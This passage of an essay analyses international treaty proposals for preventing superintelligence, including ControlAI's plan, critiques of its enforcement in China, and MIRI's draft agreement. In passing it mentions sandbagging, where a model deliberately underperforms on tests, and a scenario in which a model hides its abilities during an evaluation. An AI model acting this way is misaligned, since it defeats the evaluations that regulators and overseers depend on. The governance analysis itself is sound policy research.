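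*Keep the Future Human* presents the cost to the rest of the industry as less serious. It predicts that AI would still be an enormous industry under a cap on compute, because companies would put their resources into making smaller systems better and more specialised. That is plausible, but this kind of algorithmic progress would also make the cap less effective, so the more successfully companies adapted, the sooner regulators would have to lower it.

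A government could also limit the immediate burden of regulation by waiting for evidence, as the LessWrong commenter preferred. *Proactive If-Then Safety Cases* describes a reactive policy under which rules on self-improvement would begin only after some group had built an AI that improved itself faster than the group could improve it directly, and that outperformed the best existing models. According to the essay, most governments would accept this policy easily, but the first case could be an unacceptable catastrophe. It argues for acting earlier, when an AI demonstrates many of the key skills for rapid automated AI research. Governments would then require careful oversight and restrict access to the system, without necessarily banning it.

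## Whether states would join and comply

A country could gain little from even excellent domestic rules if a rival stayed out of the treaty or ignored it. Both known entries in Apart Research's June 2025 sprint, which ControlAI co-hosted, concluded that the plan gave states too few reasons to join or stay.

### Restrictions first, rewards later

Gideon Daniel Giftson T's entry, which has two titles, *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* and *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems*, reviews each of the plan's six policies. In the abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Giftson T argues that the policies on AI capabilities are technically unsound and that states need more incentives to sign. Giftson T also finds the licensing framework inequitable and says ControlAI didn't plan for "black-swan events", rare disasters that nobody foresees. One likely inequity is that American and Chinese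 companies already know how to build models near the licensing threshold and can afford the paperwork, while a newcomer elsewhere would face the full cost with its first large model.

Giftson T proposes overseeing chips from manufacture onward, and a moratorium on general AI until researchers have the tools to analyse it. The moratorium would probably make the incentive problem worse, because states would give up more than under Phase 0, which lets them keep developing general AI below a ceiling. Giftson T concedes that even with these changes nobody could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

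The sprint's reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and highlighted its points about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test to look less capable, and about the lack of incentives to join the treaty in Phase 0. The incentives are lacking because GUARD, the main reward for joining, belongs to Phase 1, so states would accept the restrictions first and wait for the benefits. ControlAI could found GUARD as soon as the treaty opened for signature, but a new laboratory might need years to produce anything worth sharing.

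### Regulators in a one-party state

The other known entry is the most detailed criticism of the plan's politics. Its author examined how Phase 0 would work in China and later published the argument on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The author thought that research on AI treaties too often treats countries as abstract players in a game and ignores how each one is governed. In the author's view, ControlAI assumes that regulators can be independent, local officials will enforce national rules, companies will police themselves, and a government that signs will still want the treaty years later.

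*A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". These regulators could stop a training run, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. The author considers such independence unrealistic in China, where the central government, local governments and companies can all put pressure on a regulator. In the author's scenario, the regulator fails gradually, first letting a company under-report one training run, then accepting a test in which the model hid its abilities. Eventually the company is close to superintelligence, and the regulator either hasn't noticed or is helping.

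The best-known precedent in the critique is Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. In 2020 China's securities regulator blocked Ant's stock market listing at the last minute. The author says central authorities pushed for this after Jack Ma, Ant's founder, publicly criticised the country's financial regulation. The case is weak evidence for the slow capture in the author's scenario because, although the regulator followed political orders, the orders were to act against a powerful company. It suggests that a Chinese regulator could be very strict with an AI company while Party leaders wanted that, and could stop as soon as they changed their minds. The author's other evidence, a 2025 report on AI safety in China, fits the scenario better. It described enforcement of existing AI rules as "selective and uneven", with bursts of activity that follow the leadership's priorities.

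The author would replace the demand for independence with one for competence and outside verification, and offers China's civil nuclear industry as a model. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese sites and works with two national bodies, both inside Party-led ministries. ControlAI could adopt this change fairly easily, since it already wants a similar agency in Phase 1, though the agency would have to start work in Phase 0. But a government would have much more reason to hide a military AI project from inspectors than to hide problems at a civil power station.

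### Local officials and companies

Even a determined government in Beijing would leave much of the daily enforcement to local officials. Their careers depend on growth, investment and prestige, and an AI company can bring all three. The author imagines a company becoming a "regional champion" and its local government then delaying inspections and filtering the information that reaches the national regulator.

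China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017 is a good precedent for local obstruction. Officials in Hebei and Shandong, two heavily polluted provinces, protected local industry by under-reporting emissions, switching off air quality monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed only when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities. An AI treaty would give local officials many similar opportunities, because the plan also relies on cloud providers and chip companies to help enforce it. The author mentions the cloud computing centres in Guizhou, a less developed province that has strong reasons to protect them.

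Members of a treaty can't easily write into it that they distrust a signatory's local officials, so the author suggests "capacity-building" as a polite cover. An international body would supply equipment, training and standard procedures while watching what happened. The author also considers giving the Communist Party a larger role, citing research that links Party involvement to more transparent food safety regulation, but is unsure about this.

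As for companies, the author objects that ControlAI took its examples of successful regulation from Western industries such as pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where legal liability pushes companies to set up review boards and train staff to follow the rules. The author thinks Chinese technology companies have thin profit margins, weaker liability and less predictable enforcement, so they have more reason to evade the rules and face less risk when they do. A company might keep each piece of its declared work below the compute threshold and satisfy an auditor who looked only at internal paperwork.

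The author's example is Pinduoduo, a Chinese online retailer whose apps exploited weaknesses in Android to collect excessive user data and interfere with rival apps. The author says the company's internal oversight bodies were too weak to stop this. One scandal can't show that Chinese companies cheat more often than Western ones, and the author accepts that a company anywhere might evade the threshold. The example is more useful as a reason for a treaty not to rely on any company's own review board.

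The author suggests technical checks, such as chips that record how a company uses them and saved copies of a model from different stages of training. But Chinese chipmakers would have to build these features, and Chinese officials would have to check the records. Many technology companies in China have Communist Party committees, and the author thinks the committees could help if they cared about AI safety.

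Several of these repairs give Beijing more control over its companies and provinces, which would make the treaty much easier to enforce if Beijing wanted to comply. But the same inspectors and Party committees could help hide a violation if Beijing decided to commit one, and no independent regulator would be there to expose it.

### When a country can make its own chips

The author predicts that national interest will be the biggest challenge for any ambitious AI treaty. If a country breaks the agreement, other members can cut off its supplies and markets. That would do great harm to a country that relies on foreign chips but less to one that makes its own, especially if the others respond slowly. The author considers the United States already self-sufficient in chips and thinks China could be soon. China might then decide that reaching advanced AI first is worth more than the treaty.

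Three cases support the claim that governments leave treaties once they stop being useful. North Korea stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until it could develop nuclear weapons, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when missile defence became a higher priority, and Russia withdrew from a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. Only the North Korean case is much like the chip argument, since the United States and Russia left because their priorities had changed, not because they no longer needed a supplier.

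It therefore matters how soon China could make enough of its own advanced chips. In a post about countries that refuse to join its own proposed agreement, MIRI describes a narrow supply chain. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and three Korean and American companies dominate the memory market. MIRI says China is trying to replicate every step but is making slow progress, which suggests that the danger isn't immediate. The United States is also less self-sufficient than the critique assumes, because it depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

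But ControlAI wants a prohibition that lasts 20 years, and even slow progress might let China make its own advanced chips in that time. The author recommends a mix of penalties and rewards from the beginning, including sanctions, access to markets and advanced chips, prestigious roles in GUARD, and exclusive use of models that have passed safety tests. A promise of chips would be worth less every year as China learned to make them. The author also proposes sharing the wealth from any safe and highly profitable AI. That promise would hold its value better, because China would still want its share after it no longer needed other countries' chips.

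The argument also assumes that a country gains by reaching advanced AI first. Miotti (2026) disputes this in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an article from ControlAI's later campaign, arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A government that believed this wouldn't build superintelligence just because it had the chips, since its own citizens would die too. But it might not know what its rivals believed. MIRI accepts that a state may take the risk if it thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone can stop it, and that other states may then join the race. Verification would help because it would let a government see what a rival's data centres are doing, even if it couldn't tell what the rival's leaders think.

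### Two versions of the criticism

The China critique is gentler on LessWrong than on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the Forum version, the author writes that regulatory independence in China "isn't really an aspiration, let alone a reality" and that capture by political or industry interests is normal. On LessWrong, the author writes only that independence "faces a lot of challenges". In the Forum version, the treaty collapses after China secretly breaks the rules and the United States responds, whereas on LessWrong either country might break them first, and does so openly. The LessWrong version also opens with a warning that criticism of this kind can encourage an us-versus-them view of China and make cooperation harder.

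The four objections are the same in both versions, despite the change in tone. In both, the author thinks that modest revisions could fix some of the problems, and that China's centralised system might even have advantages, because Party leaders could impose safety commitments on companies directly. The author also thinks the United States and the leading AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle than China. Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, who co-wrote the plan, gave feedback on the sprint entry and on an early draft of the post. ControlAI evidently wanted to hear this criticism, but neither man's feedback is public, so it's unclear how much of the criticism they accepted.

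### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty with much the same aim as ControlAI's plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. It cites ControlAI's collection of quotations about AI risk and a 2023 proposal for a multinational AI consortium that Miotti co-wrote, but not *A Narrow Path*. The draft deals with most of the problems that the China critique raised, though it isn't a response to ControlAI's plan.

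The limits are much stricter than ControlAI's. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which ControlAI would require a licence, and monitor those above 10^22. They would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other AI chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so 16 of them running constantly at full speed would take about two years to reach the banned level.

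The agreement depends much less on independent regulators, which should work better than relying on a Chinese regulator to oppose the Party. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to distrust each other and would support each country's own efforts to check on the other. Inspectors would start with continuous physical access to the chips. MIRI adds that members could demand an inspection within 24 hours if they had credible concerns, and that the coalition would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

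Local officials could still obstruct the search for existing chips, which the coalition has to find before it can monitor them. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on each country's own police and other law enforcement agencies to find them. A province that once switched off its air quality monitors might also fail to report a data centre. As a second check, intelligence agencies would look for hidden sites by tracking chip sales and power consumption.

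MIRI also gives a better answer than Phase 0 does to Docker's question about what Nigeria would get for signing. It expects smaller countries to hesitate because monitoring would be expensive relative to their economies, so richer members would share the cost and provide technical help. Members could also use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial AI. Countries that stayed out would get no advanced chips, and members might ban imports of their AI services.

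A large member that wanted to leave would be much harder to deal with. Under MIRI's agreement, it would have 12 months to help neutralise its own AI data centres, and if it then raced for superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions, launch cyberattacks and finally seize or disable its hardware. But a government that has decided to race may refuse to neutralise anything. China's position would be especially strong if it had learned to make its own chips while a member.

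MIRI's historical examples aren't very reassuring. It cites the sanctions on North Korea and the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as ways to deal with countries that pursue forbidden technology. North Korea got its weapons anyway, and Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. MIRI hopes for at least as much adherence as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has, but that treaty didn't stop North Korea despite having 191 parties. Scher and colleagues say nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, so by their own standard an equally successful AI treaty could fail.

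### Whether the United States would sign

In a forum discussion of MIRI's agreement, one reader worried that it would never get started. The reader asked why the United States would join if China wanted to adopt the agreement, when it could accuse China of trying to slow it down. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. In 2025 they estimated that a Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. That isn't much to give up if the alternative is a serious risk of extinction, but they judged that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

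In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) notes that Silicon Valley leaders often say they have to keep racing because of China, although the fiercest pressure seems to come from one another. If so, a treaty with China would remove their main excuse for racing but leave much of the pressure on them. This supports ControlAI's decision to combine a treaty with national laws, since only a rule that binds every American company would stop them from racing each other.

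American opinion on a treaty was less uniformly hostile by the summer of 2026. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reported that Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, had said a treaty with China would probably have to be "on the table". The US and Chinese governments then agreed to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt.

Policy analysts expected far less from these talks than ControlAI was asking for. Before the first session in September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both countries to discuss the risk of losing control of advanced models, but said nobody should expect a treaty. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel" and describes it as modest. The main earlier success, also modest, was a November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden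 and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that this statement was brief and non-binding, yet went further than anything the two governments had agreed on any other shared problem in 15 years. ControlAI's treaty would require both governments to accept binding limits on their most valuable industry and let foreigners check their compliance.

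China Focus also argues that cooperation possible today may not be possible later, and points to a decade in which American tariffs and export controls mostly led companies to reroute their business with China. If companies find ways around chip controls as well, cutting off China's supply could stop being an effective threat before China has a complete chip industry of its own. That is a good reason to seek an agreement early. But the earlier China signs, the more of the 20 years it might spend in the treaty after other members can no longer enforce it by withholding chips.
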